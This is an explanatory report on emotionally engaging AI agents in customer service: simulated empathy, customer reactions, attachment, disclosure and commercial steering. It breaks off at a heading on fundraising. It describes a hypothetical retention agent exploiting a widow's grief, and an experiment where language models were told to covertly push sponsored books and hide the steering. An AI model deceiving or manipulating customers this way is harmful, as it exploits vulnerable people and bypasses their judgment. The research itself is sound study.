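# Psychological and Organisational Risks of Emotionally Engaging AI Agents in Customer-Facing Work

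## What these agents are and how they are built

An emotionally engaging agent is an AI system that talks with customers and is designed to detect, express or respond to emotion. Companies use these agents on the phone, in chat windows and in messaging apps to answer questions, sell, collect donations and talk to customers who want to leave. Most new agents run on a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. Older chatbots mainly looked up stored answers. Agents can also open an account record, change a plan or end a contract.

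Much of what customers hear from these systems is simulated empathy, meaning words or tone that express understanding of a customer's feelings, whether or not the system feels anything. The term is neutral, since simulated empathy can help a customer through a difficult moment but can also cost them money.

### How many companies use them

The broadest count for the United States comes from a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, only about one in ten of those asked. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a working paper based on the survey, puts AI use at about 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Of the firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, the most common function. That is roughly 9% of all firms, but it includes those using AI to draft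 advertisements as well as those using it to telephone customers. In the European Union, a fifth of businesses used AI in 2025, and 8.8% used it to generate written or spoken language, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* (2026).

Figures on agents in particular tend to come from firms with an interest in the subject. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9% said their organisations were scaling agents in service operations and 8% in marketing and sales. The figure for chatbots of any kind, including those that only employees use, was 47%. The survey in Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten gewinnen im Schweizer Kundenservice an Boden* (2026) found that more than a third of companies in Switzerland already use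 AI agents in customer service, mainly to support employees. Much of the gap between a third and 9% probably comes from wording, since a company that tries an agent in one team is using it but not yet scaling it.

Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises technology buyers, surveyed 199 heads of customer service in April and May and found that their spending on AI had risen by 38% while their total budgets had grown by 2%. The respondents still rated live chat and the telephone as their most valuable channels.

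### Why companies want them warm

Companies have reasonable grounds for using these agents. An agent can answer at three in the morning and explain a tariff four times without changing its tone. It can also take calls from angry customers that employees would otherwise have to sit through, though how much this helps employees depends largely on which calls are left for them.

Customers may also prefer agents that talk emotionally. Terrence Chong, a marketing lecturer at UNSW Business School in Sydney, and colleagues had 600 American adults chat with "Penny", an automated financial coach. They varied whether Penny looked human or robotic and whether its conversation was emotional or purely functional. UNSW BusinessThink's *How businesses can leverage AI agents (without crossing the line)* reports that when the team presented Penny as a servant that carries out tasks, people felt more confident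 using a robotic Penny that talked emotionally. The team had expected functional talk to work best in that role. The researchers also measured willingness to pay. Both measures are useful to a seller, but they are weaker evidence that customers were better off, and the study found that the benefits fell away once people relied on the agent too much.

### A call to cancel

Anne Lowther is an invented customer whose husband died three weeks ago. She rings their television and broadband provider to cancel the contract, and an AI agent answers.

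*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents from the software company Veris AI, describes two main ways of handling incoming sound. In a cascade, one model turns speech into text, a language model selects actions and generates a reply, and a third model converts the reply to speech. A speech-to-speech system centres on one model that takes in and produces audio. The difference matters to Mrs Lowther because a transcript of her words can lose the catch in her voice.

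A transcript can also get the words wrong, especially over a phone line. *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) describes an agent that uses a speech recogniser Google had tuned for telephone audio, because it handled noisy, compressed calls much better than the general open-source recognisers tested. Errors still get through. Under the sample instructions in *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of phone agents, the language model should treat nonsensical text as a probable mishearing and ask the caller to repeat it. An agent following them would ask Mrs Lowther to repeat "he passed away" if the software garbled it.

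The agent also needs access to Mrs Lowther's account. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, describes a voice agent as a language-model agent with speech added. The language-model agent reads and changes records through small programs called "tools", but first it has to establish who is calling. The agent in the Veris test, which manages cards for a fictional bank, must match the caller's name and either an address or a phone number before it discloses anything. If they do not match, it gives the caller another number to ring. A rule like that could stop Mrs Lowther at once if the contract were in her husband's name alone. In this example the contract is in both names, so the tools return a record showing a customer since 2011, a full sports package, no late payments and eight months left to run.

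Next the system may estimate how she feels. The simplest method, sentiment analysis, scores the words of the conversation. Some systems can also analyse the caller's voice. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, infers the speaker's gender, age and emotional state from the audio. It includes these guesses in its chain of reasoning, the text it generates before answering, and adapts its reply to them. For Mrs Lowther the result might be "woman, about seventy, sad". Such guesses can be wrong, because some bereaved people sound brisk and a tired voice can resemble a sad one. JD.com reports strong results on public test sets, but those tests differ considerably from a call with a bereaved customer on a bad line.

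How the agent uses the guess depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) detail how they built such a prompt. They sampled about 1,000 recorded sales calls, identified the best salespeople, and extracted their persuasive techniques, answers to objections and ways of closing. The resulting prompt tells the agent to book an installation appointment and to adopt a warm, empathetic persona that avoids pushiness. It supplies a reply to each common objection and forbids invented offers. It also has slots for the customer's plan and how long they have been a customer, so the agent can mention a loyalty upgrade to someone who joined in 2019.

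The first version was too polite to sell effectively. It let customers ramble and sometimes never tried to book an appointment. The team made booking its explicit primary goal, weakened its instruction on politeness, and trained the model further on product questions and a dozen examples of well-handled objections. Its scores for objection handling and sales drive then rose by roughly 20%.

A retention agent would need much the same parts as the sales agent, with "keep the customer" in place of "book the installation". This is an inference from telesales, and it is limited because the team chose telesales partly because such calls avoid highly charged situations like Mrs Lowther's.

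The reply then needs a tone, which depends on wording in a chat window and also on the voice over the phone. The language model in JoyAI-Talker passes its text to a speech generator with a speaking instruction in ordinary language, such as slow and soft. It can also insert markers for ten kinds of vocal event, including a laugh, a cough and a sigh. One of JD.com's own examples puts a sigh before "I understand. Let us try another solution." To train the voice, the company converted expressive performances from films and other media into the assistant's voice, so the sigh that Mrs Lowther hears may originally have been an actor's. Builders have a further reason to aim for an expressive tone, because some tests reward it. *VoiceAgentEval* (2025), a set of tests for phone agents, reserves its top mark for "emotional richness" for replies to upset callers that show "genuine care and empathy".

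During the call the model can draw on the conversation so far, and the system may keep some of it afterwards. The banking agent produces a summary of each conversation for monitoring, compliance and quality checks, and *VISAGENT* (2026), a design for public-service hotlines, shares information about the caller between specialised agents. With both in place, the cancellation line could pass on to billing that Mrs Lowther was recently widowed, which would spare her from explaining it again, but the same information could also reach sales.

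Finally, a company decides when the agent hands a customer over to a human employee. It can set the handover to happen when the caller asks for it, when an identity check fails, when the agent cannot do the task, or when certain subjects come up, such as a death. In a separate survey of 3,566 customers, Gartner (2026) found that 50% thought generative AI made service easier and 87% called the option of reaching a human essential. Gartner analyst Eric Keller advises companies to let the AI attempt a solution only when its confidence is high.

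The containment rate, a standard measure in contact centres, creates the opposite incentive. It is the share of contacts that end without reaching an employee. Meyer and colleagues count only calls that the system resolves, but a cruder count also includes callers who give up. The difference matters because, in their test, eleven agents correctly handled between 43% and 71% of simulated bank calls. Several ran on a small language model from 2025, so a company building an agent today can probably do better.

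### Detecting emotion, expressing it, using it

"Empathetic AI" sounds like one feature. It covers at least three design choices, and a company can make each without the others.

A system detects emotion when it infers a customer's state from text, voice or face, and expresses emotion when it produces sympathetic words or a gentle voice. The telesales agent expresses warmth without dedicated emotion detection, which its makers list as future work. Conversely, a company could detect Mrs Lowther's distress and respond only by moving her to the front of the queue for an employee, without having the machine express sympathy.

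Using emotion to reach a commercial goal is a further decision, and the people who set sales targets may have more say in it than the engineers. Suppose an agent first replies to a widowed customer, "I'm so sorry about your husband. There's no rush at all." If the company has instructed it to settle the matter, the agent then ends the contract from the date of death, waives the remaining eight months and confirms this in writing. The sympathy has given her a moment to collect herself. If the agent has a retention target, it says the same words in the same soft voice but then uses "no rush" as a reason not to cancel, offering her half price for six months so that she need not decide anything while life is so hard.

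A supervisor who checked only that sentence would approve it both times. The discount is not a trick in itself either, since Mrs Lowther may well want to keep the broadband. A good test is whether the agent tells her early and clearly that she can cancel today and what it would cost.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two terms from the study of people

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. If the agent tells Mrs Lowther that broadband alone would cost £20 a month less, that is rational persuasion, because she can check the figure and weigh it. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, such as telling her "He'd have hated to see his channels go" or inventing a deadline.

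These definitions follow Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and they set coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, apart from it. They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If the agent tries the line about the channels and Mrs Lowther cancels anyway, the outcome is fine. On their account the attempt still harmed her, because it did not respect her ability to decide for herself. (EU law looks mainly to the outcome.)

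The word "deliberately" makes their definition hard to apply to software. A human seller who exploits a widow's guilt knows what he is doing, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a model. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem by counting manipulative cues in the model's writing, which are recognisable moves such as a guilt appeal or false urgency. This is enough to measure manipulation, but it does not settle who is to blame when a company sets only a target and the model makes guilt appeals without being instructed to.

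Companies have long required human staff to show warmth. *The Managed Heart* (1983), by the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, introduced the term "emotional labour" for managing the feelings one displays as part of a paid job. Hochschild studied flight attendants, whose airline wanted them to appear warmer than they might feel, and bill collectors, whose employers wanted them to appear harsher. Some workers only put on the expression. Others work themselves into the feeling, which Hochschild called deep acting, and can over time lose track of which feelings are their own. An employee on the retention desk who keeps a gentle voice through the fortieth cancellation of the day is doing emotional labour. An AI agent gives the company a similar display without that effort from an employee, but it also removes a person who might quietly have dropped the script on hearing Mrs Lowther.

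Mind perception is the degree to which people credit something with thoughts and feelings. The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found in 2007 that people judge other minds by their capacity to feel and their capacity to plan and act. If Mrs Lowther apologises to the agent for crying, or stays on the line because hanging up seems rude, she is treating it as something that can feel, even if she knows it is software.

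## How customers react to simulated empathy

Emotional language encourages mind perception, the sense that an agent has a mind. Companies that build warm agents hope this will lead customers to trust the agent, and therefore to tell it more, take its advice and end the call satisfied. But customers can also end up disappointed, since people expect more from something that seems to have a mind.

Researchers have mostly tested these links one at a time. Studies of satisfaction have used service settings, though often with students or paid online participants who only imagine having a problem. Studies of trust in these settings have been smaller. The evidence on disclosure and attachment comes mainly from general chatbots and from companion apps, which people use for company rather than for customer service.

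### From a name to a mind

Small changes can make a chatbot seem more like a person. In *Blame the Bot*, a marketing paper on angry customers, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) showed each of 121 people one of three versions of a simple service chatbot. Participants rated how much it seemed to have traits such as a personality, intentions and consciousness, on a scale from 1 to 7. A version called "the Automated Customer Service Center" averaged 2.38. Naming it Jamie and having it write "I" raised the average to 4.14, and adding a picture of Jamie raised it only to 4.39. In the next experiment, users of all three versions were still fairly sure that they were dealing with software.

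Jamie had a name and a pronoun but offered no sympathy. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing simulated empathy by comparing a service chatbot that responded to emotion with one that did not. The 30 participants rated the emotion-sensitive chatbot as more trustworthy and more competent, although it was no better at resolving their problems. The sample is very small, but if the result holds up, it is a concern because customers would trust the chatbot more without getting better help.

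This kind of trust probably affects what customers do next. Ting Yu, a researcher on the experiment with the financial coach Penny, told UNSW BusinessThink that customers' confidence in an agent's capabilities influences whether they will use its advice. Mrs Lowther might accept a wrong figure for her cancellation fee because the agent sounded kind.

### Cheerful chatbots

Customers tend to give better ratings to employees who seem pleased to help them, and many companies have assumed that the same is true of chatbots. Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang tested this assumption in three laboratory experiments, published as *Bots with Feelings* (2022). The chatbots expressed emotion simply, through words such as "delighted" and "happy" and more exclamation marks.

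Mitchell (2023) reports in the *Wall Street Journal* that 155 Georgia Tech students in the first experiment dealt with either a human or a chatbot, and knew which. Some received the message "I am handling your request today" and others "I am delighted to handle your request today!" Cheerfulness raised the average score for the human from 5.86 to 6.57 out of 7, but made no significant difference to satisfaction with the chatbot.

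That flat result may combine two opposite reactions. In the second experiment, as Carrier Management describes it, 88 participants imagined returning a textbook with the help of a cheerful or a neutral chatbot, then rated what kind of relationship they expect from a service agent. Those with a "communal" orientation, who want something casual and personal, were more satisfied with the cheerful chatbot (6.35) than with the neutral one (5.46). Those with an "exchange" orientation, who want to get the job done, were less satisfied with the cheerful chatbot (6.28) than with the neutral one (6.71). Ratings of service quality followed the same pattern.

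The third experiment, with 177 undergraduates, was designed to find the reason. In Delve's interview *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don't Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service*, Han explains that people catch a good mood from a cheerful chatbot without noticing, much as they do from a cheerful person. But they also believe that machines cannot feel, so a chatbot that says it is "delighted" contradicts their expectations, and they rate the service lower. On average, the two effects cancel out.

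The experiments provide stronger evidence that cheerfulness does not reliably help than that it harms a particular kind of customer. The 88 participants were split across two chatbots and two orientations, so some of the averages may rest on about twenty students each. Participants also reported their orientation after the chat, so the chat itself could have influenced their answers. A company would also struggle to act on the finding because, as Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) points out, it does not know what a customer expects when the conversation starts.

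Customers' reactions depend on their mood as well as their expectations. According to *AI-chatbots' positive emotional expression may backfire* (2026), customers who already feel moderately or very positive become more satisfied as the chatbot expresses stronger positive emotion. Among customers who feel little positive emotion, a small amount from the chatbot raises satisfaction, but too much lowers it.

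### Angry customers

Crolic and colleagues found that a humanlike chatbot did damage when customers were angry, as people who contact customer service often are. They began with 461,689 chats from a mobile phone company in one European country, recorded in 2016 and 2017. The company's chatbot appeared as a cartoon young woman whose web page listed her likes and dislikes.

Since every customer saw the same character, the researchers could not compare her with a plainer one. They counted how often customers typed her name, as a sign of treating her like a person, and measured anger using a dictionary of angry words. Among customers who used angry words, those who used the name more gave lower satisfaction ratings. Among customers who used no angry words, using the name made no difference to ratings. This evidence is suggestive at best. Only 7.5% of chats had a rating, though the researchers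 corrected for this statistically, and an angry customer may well use a chatbot's name sarcastically.

The four experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled which chatbot participants used and whether the scenario was meant to anger them. Online participants read about a problem with a camera that they needed for a trip. In the angry version, the company had also kept them on hold and passed them from one employee to another. They then chatted with either the plain "Automated Customer Service Center" or the humanlike Jamie. Both chatbots followed the same script and usually left the problem half solved. The main averages were as follows.

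| Customers | What they rated | Plain chatbot | Humanlike chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral | Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.44 (not significant) |
| Sad (a companion experiment) | Satisfaction | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Angry, problem left unclear | The company (1–7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry | Intention to buy (1–7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Angry, after a warning not to expect much | The company (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.32 (not significant) |

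Crolic and colleagues attribute the damage to expectations. Before the chat, participants expected more of Jamie than of the plain chatbot (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7), but afterwards they rated the two chatbots' performance about equally. Jamie therefore fell further short of expectations for everyone who used it, and angry people are more likely to blame someone and punish them for it.

Two findings support this account. Angry customers no longer minded the chatbot being humanlike when it fully solved their problem. The penalty also disappeared when the chatbot warned people beforehand that it was only a bot and that they should keep their expectations low.

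Several of these results are only just statistically significant, and one interaction effect falls short. They all point the same way, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The chatbots were also primitive and used drop-down menus for much of the conversation. Today's AI agents can solve far more problems, so the penalty should be smaller for them if this explanation is right. It will not disappear while agents still fail often, as they did in the Veris test of bank calls.

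The sad participants are the most relevant to Mrs Lowther, and they preferred Jamie. If she is grieving rather than angry, a humanlike agent may well suit her. Her son, ringing for the third time about a bill in his dead father's name, is more likely to resent it, and he may complain about it to an employee who takes over his call.

### "I share your frustration"

In a later paper, "Bots with Empathy", Han, Yin and Zhang studied chatbots that acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions after a service had gone wrong. They ran three experiments, one of which used a live chatbot built on a large language model. The sympathetic messages often provoked reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their control or crosses a boundary (University of South Florida, *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions*, 2026). Customers disliked the idea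 of a machine recognising their feelings, and they judged the chatbot less competent and the service worse. The same kind of empathy from a human employee still worked (University of South Florida, *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse*, 2026).

Customers' reactions may also depend on what the chatbot says it is sorry about. *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, an earlier conference paper by Han, Yin and Zhang (2022), distinguished sympathy for a customer's bad experience from sympathy over the chatbot's own mistakes. They proposed that "I'm sorry your parcel arrived broken" makes a chatbot seem warmer, while "I'm sorry, it must be frustrating that I keep misunderstanding you" makes it seem less competent. Their experiments gave what they call suggestive evidence for both effects. It is not obvious how to reconcile the first effect with their later findings. One possible explanation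 is that customers accept regret about an event more easily than a remark about their state of mind. If so, an agent could safely tell Mrs Lowther that it is sorry her husband has died, but should not tell her that she sounds upset.

People object to simulated empathy partly because of its source, whatever the words. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations and received empathic replies, all generated by AI. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after receiving them. The difference held for short and long replies, for quick and delayed ones, and for different language models.

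The penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. That makes sense, because an AI can plausibly understand that a contract has eight months left to run, but "my heart goes out to you" is only sincere if the speaker has feelings. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants would rather wait days or weeks for a human reply than get one from a chatbot immediately.

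These were brief written exchanges about people's troubles and did not involve a company or a bill. A customer with a service problem may care more about getting it fixed than about who is comforting them. Still, a company that values warmth has a reason to be vague about whether a caller is talking to software. Rubin and colleagues also found that people thought less of a supposedly human reply if they suspected that AI had helped with it. Employees who use AI suggestions to answer customers could therefore lose some goodwill, even when they are sincere.

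### When simulated empathy helps

AI can write empathic replies very well, which may make up for much of the penalty. In one study from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined upsetting events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and received a reply that actually came from that source.

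Across four studies, people chose to get a reply from a human more often than from an AI. When they chose the AI, they rated its replies as better, as more effective at making them feel heard and even as showing more effort. The human writers in the first study were undergraduate research assistants, but a later study used replies that raters had picked for quality or that trained crisis responders had written. Because participants chose their source, the AI's ratings come disproportionately from people willing to hear from it. A customer whom the phone system connects to an AI agent hasn't made that choice.

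*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises another experiment that helps reconcile this with Rubin and colleagues' results. People generally felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. When both were labelled correctly, AI and human replies made people feel about equally heard. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* finds both effects across the recent literature, along with a continuing preference for humans.

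Disclosing that empathy comes from a chatbot may work in the chatbot's favour. *Why Consumers Prefer Chatbots' Simulated Empathy* (2026) covers four experiments on empathy that people know or believe to be simulated. It considers the idea that people expect less real feeling from a chatbot than from a human, and so do not hold its absence against the chatbot as they might against a bored employee who hypocritically says "I feel for you".

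In a setting closer to customer service, Gelbrich and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional support from a digital assistant*, ran four experiments in which an assistant encouraged or reassured customers who had succeeded or failed at a task. Its support made them more satisfied and more persistent in using the service because the assistant seemed warm. Persistence matters a lot to a customer with a benefit claim or a complicated return. The customers in these experiments were trying to complete a task, whereas those in "Bots with Empathy" had a grievance, which could explain much of the disagreement between the two sets of results.

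There is less evidence from live customer service, because recent field experiments there have looked mainly at how AI and employees work together. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, measures the empathy of the human workers who take over chats from the AI. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a randomised experiment in which AI assisted human agents in online chats. Neither study shows whether a company's own AI agent should say "I'm so sorry". A company could find out fairly cheaply by randomly giving half its callers a plainer version. It should count solved problems as well as satisfaction, because Brun and colleagues found that trust rose even though no more problems were solved.

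### Attachment through repeated contact

Customers are unlikely to grow fond of a broadband company after one sympathetic call. Companion apps are different because people talk to the same character every day. "AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets", a May 2026 working paper by Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, applies attachment theory to these apps. Psychologists developed the theory to describe bonds between people, and they recognise an attachment by four signs: a person wants to stay close to the other, feels distress when the other is unavailable, turns to them for comfort, and draws enough security from them to get on with life.

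De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four features of attachment (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*). In one study, 14 users of the companion app Replika had built it into routines such as lunch or bedtime. In another, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant rated it below their human relationships.

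De Freitas argues that an AI companion can outdo a human partner in some respects, because it is always available, steadily affirming and very unlikely to reject anyone. It also behaves as if it had needs, so users come to feel responsible for it, and some apps exploit this by making users feel guilty when they try to leave. In De Freitas's view, attachment becomes harmful when the companion is unreliable, for instance when an abrupt update changes its behaviour, but is not harmful in itself.

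Studies of existing users probably overstate how readily people get attached, because most of those who felt nothing have deleted the app. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning participants to conditions at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to a free choice of subject, a daily personal topic or a daily non-personal one.

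At equal amounts of use, people with the engaging voice ended up less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale, with the neutral voice in between. This suggests that emotional design alone is not enough to create dependence. These differences are small, and dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 after the first week. But people spent longer with the engaging voice, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and the advantages of voice faded among those who used it most.

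In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. The link with heavier use, which readers often take as the trial's main result, may therefore simply mean that lonely people talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did time with other people, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes such as the holidays.

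Even a businesslike agent may make customers dependent on it, which should concern companies that use one. Among heavy users, those with non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, became more dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked. Participants who were older, trusted the chatbot more, or felt that it shared their emotions also reported more dependence. These last three findings are only correlations, which the researchers offer as ideas for further trials.

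### From four weeks to ten minutes

The trial's participants each spent about two and a half hours with the chatbot over the month. A customer who calls a broadband company for ten minutes four times a year would need nearly four years to reach that total, and would probably get a differently worded agent each time. Most customers also call to get a problem solved, and are glad when they don't need to talk about it again. Of De Freitas's four signs, only turning to someone for comfort might fit Mrs Lowther's cancellation call, and one call is hardly enough for that to become a habit.

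Some of the trial's other results may carry over better, because they concern what happens within a conversation. An automated classifier judged that about 14% of the engaging voice's messages ignored the user's boundaries, for example by missing that someone was uncomfortable or needed space, compared with about 3% for text. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice modes may have cut people off before they had finished their thought. A phone agent could easily do this to a widow who stops speaking because she is crying, even on her first call.

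Other commercial agents come closer to companionship. The closest is a branded companion, a character that a company offers for regular chat, because people are meant to keep returning to it. Coaching agents come next. A client might consult a financial coach like Penny every week about matters that are both practical and frightening. The Penny researchers warn that people who rely too much on such an agent can follow it blindly and lose confidence in their own decisions. They tested this in a single session, though, so how reliance grows over months is unknown.

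A long-running account assistant, such as a banking agent that remembers past conversations, falls somewhere between coaching and the service call. Most customers will probably regard it as they do a general-purpose assistant, well below their friends. A few, perhaps living alone and worried about money, may check in with it daily. Company records would show these customers making unusually frequent contact about very little. The company should consider them before changing the assistant's voice or shutting it down, because De Freitas links such abrupt changes to distress.

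### What customers disclose, and where it goes

Customers can tell an agent a great deal without being attached to it. Fang and colleagues used a language model to score how much users revealed of their information, thoughts and feelings in each conversation. People revealed more when typing than when speaking, possibly because others can't overhear what they type. They shared more information and thoughts with the engaging voice than with the neutral voice, but no more feelings. If this holds for customer service, a warmer phone agent would mainly collect more facts, the kind of disclosure a company can use most easily.

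People can benefit from telling a machine about their troubles. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes research in which people opened up emotionally during a 25-minute conversation and benefited whether they thought they were talking to a human or an AI. The benefits can also be practical, since a customer who mentions a death, an illness or a lost job may qualify for a waived fee or a payment plan that the agent would not otherwise have offered.

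The company keeps the messages customers send. The phone company that supplied data for *Blame the Bot* had kept 1.6 million lines of text typed by its customers, which it gave to the researchers. With a language model, a company can also search such records for emotion. In the Alibaba research, a model rated the sentiment and urgency of the first message in each of 27,469 chats, and the researchers also used one to track negative feeling through a conversation. They did this to study the service, but a company could run the same analysis on every chat as it happens.

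Researchers in this field encourage companies to adapt to what they learn about customers. Crolic and colleagues advise detecting anger early and giving angry customers a less humanlike chatbot. Elizabeth Han suggests using a customer's past conversations to judge whether they would welcome emotion. Ting Yu proposes adjusting an agent's role to speech patterns such as assertiveness. These adaptations could improve service, but they all require a record of what each customer is like.

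A company can also use the same record to sell. A high urgency score identifies a customer who has no time to compare prices. Notes from a sympathetic conversation can show who is lonely, who feels guilty and who has just received a life insurance payment. Suppose Mrs Lowther, encouraged by that gentle voice, mentions that the evenings are the worst and that she leaves the television on so that the house isn't silent. She is confiding how she copes, but an agent with a retention target could use what she says to persuade her to keep her contract.

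## How agents steer what customers buy and give

A sales department can benefit from what Mrs Lowther says about her evenings only if a conversation with software can change what she does. Recent experiments suggest that it can, and substantially. In one, the share of people who chose sponsored books nearly tripled when a shopping assistant was instructed to persuade them. In another, an AI increased charitable donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. It is much less clear that emotional language caused these effects.

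### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose a book from a real catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, though the team later had to send them its price instead. Without telling participants, the software randomly selected one in five of the books it displayed to treat as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore, on average, no better than the rest and no closer to what participants had asked for. Left to themselves, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so a higher rate is a sign of steering.

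Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four replaced the search box with a chat assistant that showed five books at a time and ran on one of five leading language models of early 2026. One chat version put the sponsored book first and used the catalogue's own descriptions. In the "active persuasion" version, the system prompt instructed the model to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to mention that it was doing so. A labelled version used the same persuasion but warned participants in advance and marked the sponsored books "Sponsored". In the covert version, the model also had to keep people from noticing that it was steering them.

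Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
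| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, covert persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The chat format alone made little difference, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be chance. But compared with the search page, instructing the models to persuade moved a net 39 people in every 100 to a sponsored book. All five models had this effect, with rates from 48% to 68%. Only about 80 people used each model, so the differences between models may not be real.

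The rate was less than six points lower with labels and a warning, a difference that could be due to chance. This result is discouraging for anyone who relies on disclosure as a safeguard. The labelled and covert versions ran about two weeks after the other three, with new participants, so comparisons between the two rounds are slightly less reliable than comparisons within them.

Telling the model to be discreet cut its success by a third but hid the steering almost completely. In the covert version, 14.6% of participants noticed bias, which is not statistically different from the 11.7% who thought they saw some on the search page. Salvi and colleagues also scored participants on what share of the books they named as favoured really were sponsored, giving zero to anyone who had noticed nothing. The average was 17.9% under active persuasion, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% in the covert version.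 Most people never became suspicious, but those who did usually named the right books.

In the two versions of the experiment that concealed the sponsorship, the prompt told the model that participants had agreed to be deceived for research. A model might refuse the same instruction from a retailer that did not give this assurance. The experiment therefore measures how well these models can steer people when they comply, but not how readily they would comply with a real retailer.

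An e-book is also a cheap, low-risk purchase, and the participants weren't spending their own money. Someone choosing a mortgage would probably check the claims more carefully. But a real retailer would promote products that suited each customer, which should work better than promoting books at random. The nearest equivalent in customer service is a call in which the agent describes several options. If Mrs Lowther can cancel, keep only the broadband or take a discount, how the agent describes each option could have a large effect on her choice.

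### Satisfaction after steering

Participants showed little regret. Those the assistant had tried to persuade kept their book about as often as everyone else and were about as confident that it suited them. They rated the overall experience higher than users of the search page did (4.16 against 3.85 out of 5). Few people changed their choice even after the reveal. In the active persuasion version, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, while five switched the other way. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models had genuinely convinced people.

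A company could go further and argue that nobody was harmed, and for most of these participants it would probably be right. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of recent years, so a bad outcome was unlikely. Someone who learns about the sponsorship and still wants the book has also more or less consented after the fact.

The keep-or-cash test is weaker than it looks, though. In every version, about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most of them cannot have wanted their book very much. Participants also couldn't swap their book for the one they would have picked from neutral descriptions, so the test didn't measure what they lost by being steered. Similarly, a customer may prefer her new phone tariff to having no phone and still be paying £10 a month more than she needed to.

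Satisfaction also depends partly on the sales pitch. The assistant told people that the sponsored book was ideal for their tastes, and it often made the other four sound dull or flawed. Anyone who believed the assistant would naturally be pleased with their choice, because they never saw a fair description of the books they turned down. A customer satisfaction survey after a sales call has the same weakness.

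Akbulut and colleagues also argue that the process can wrong people even when the outcome is fine. Customers tolerate sales talk from a shop assistant on commission because they recognise it and allow for it. These participants asked for advice and got a concealed sales pitch, and fewer than one in four recognised it as biased.

People who gave up their book after the reveal acted as if the concealment mattered to them, though some may have been reacting to the mere idea of a biased adviser. A few users also gave up their book in the chat version with neutral descriptions, which had hardly steered anyone.

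### An AI against professional fundraisers

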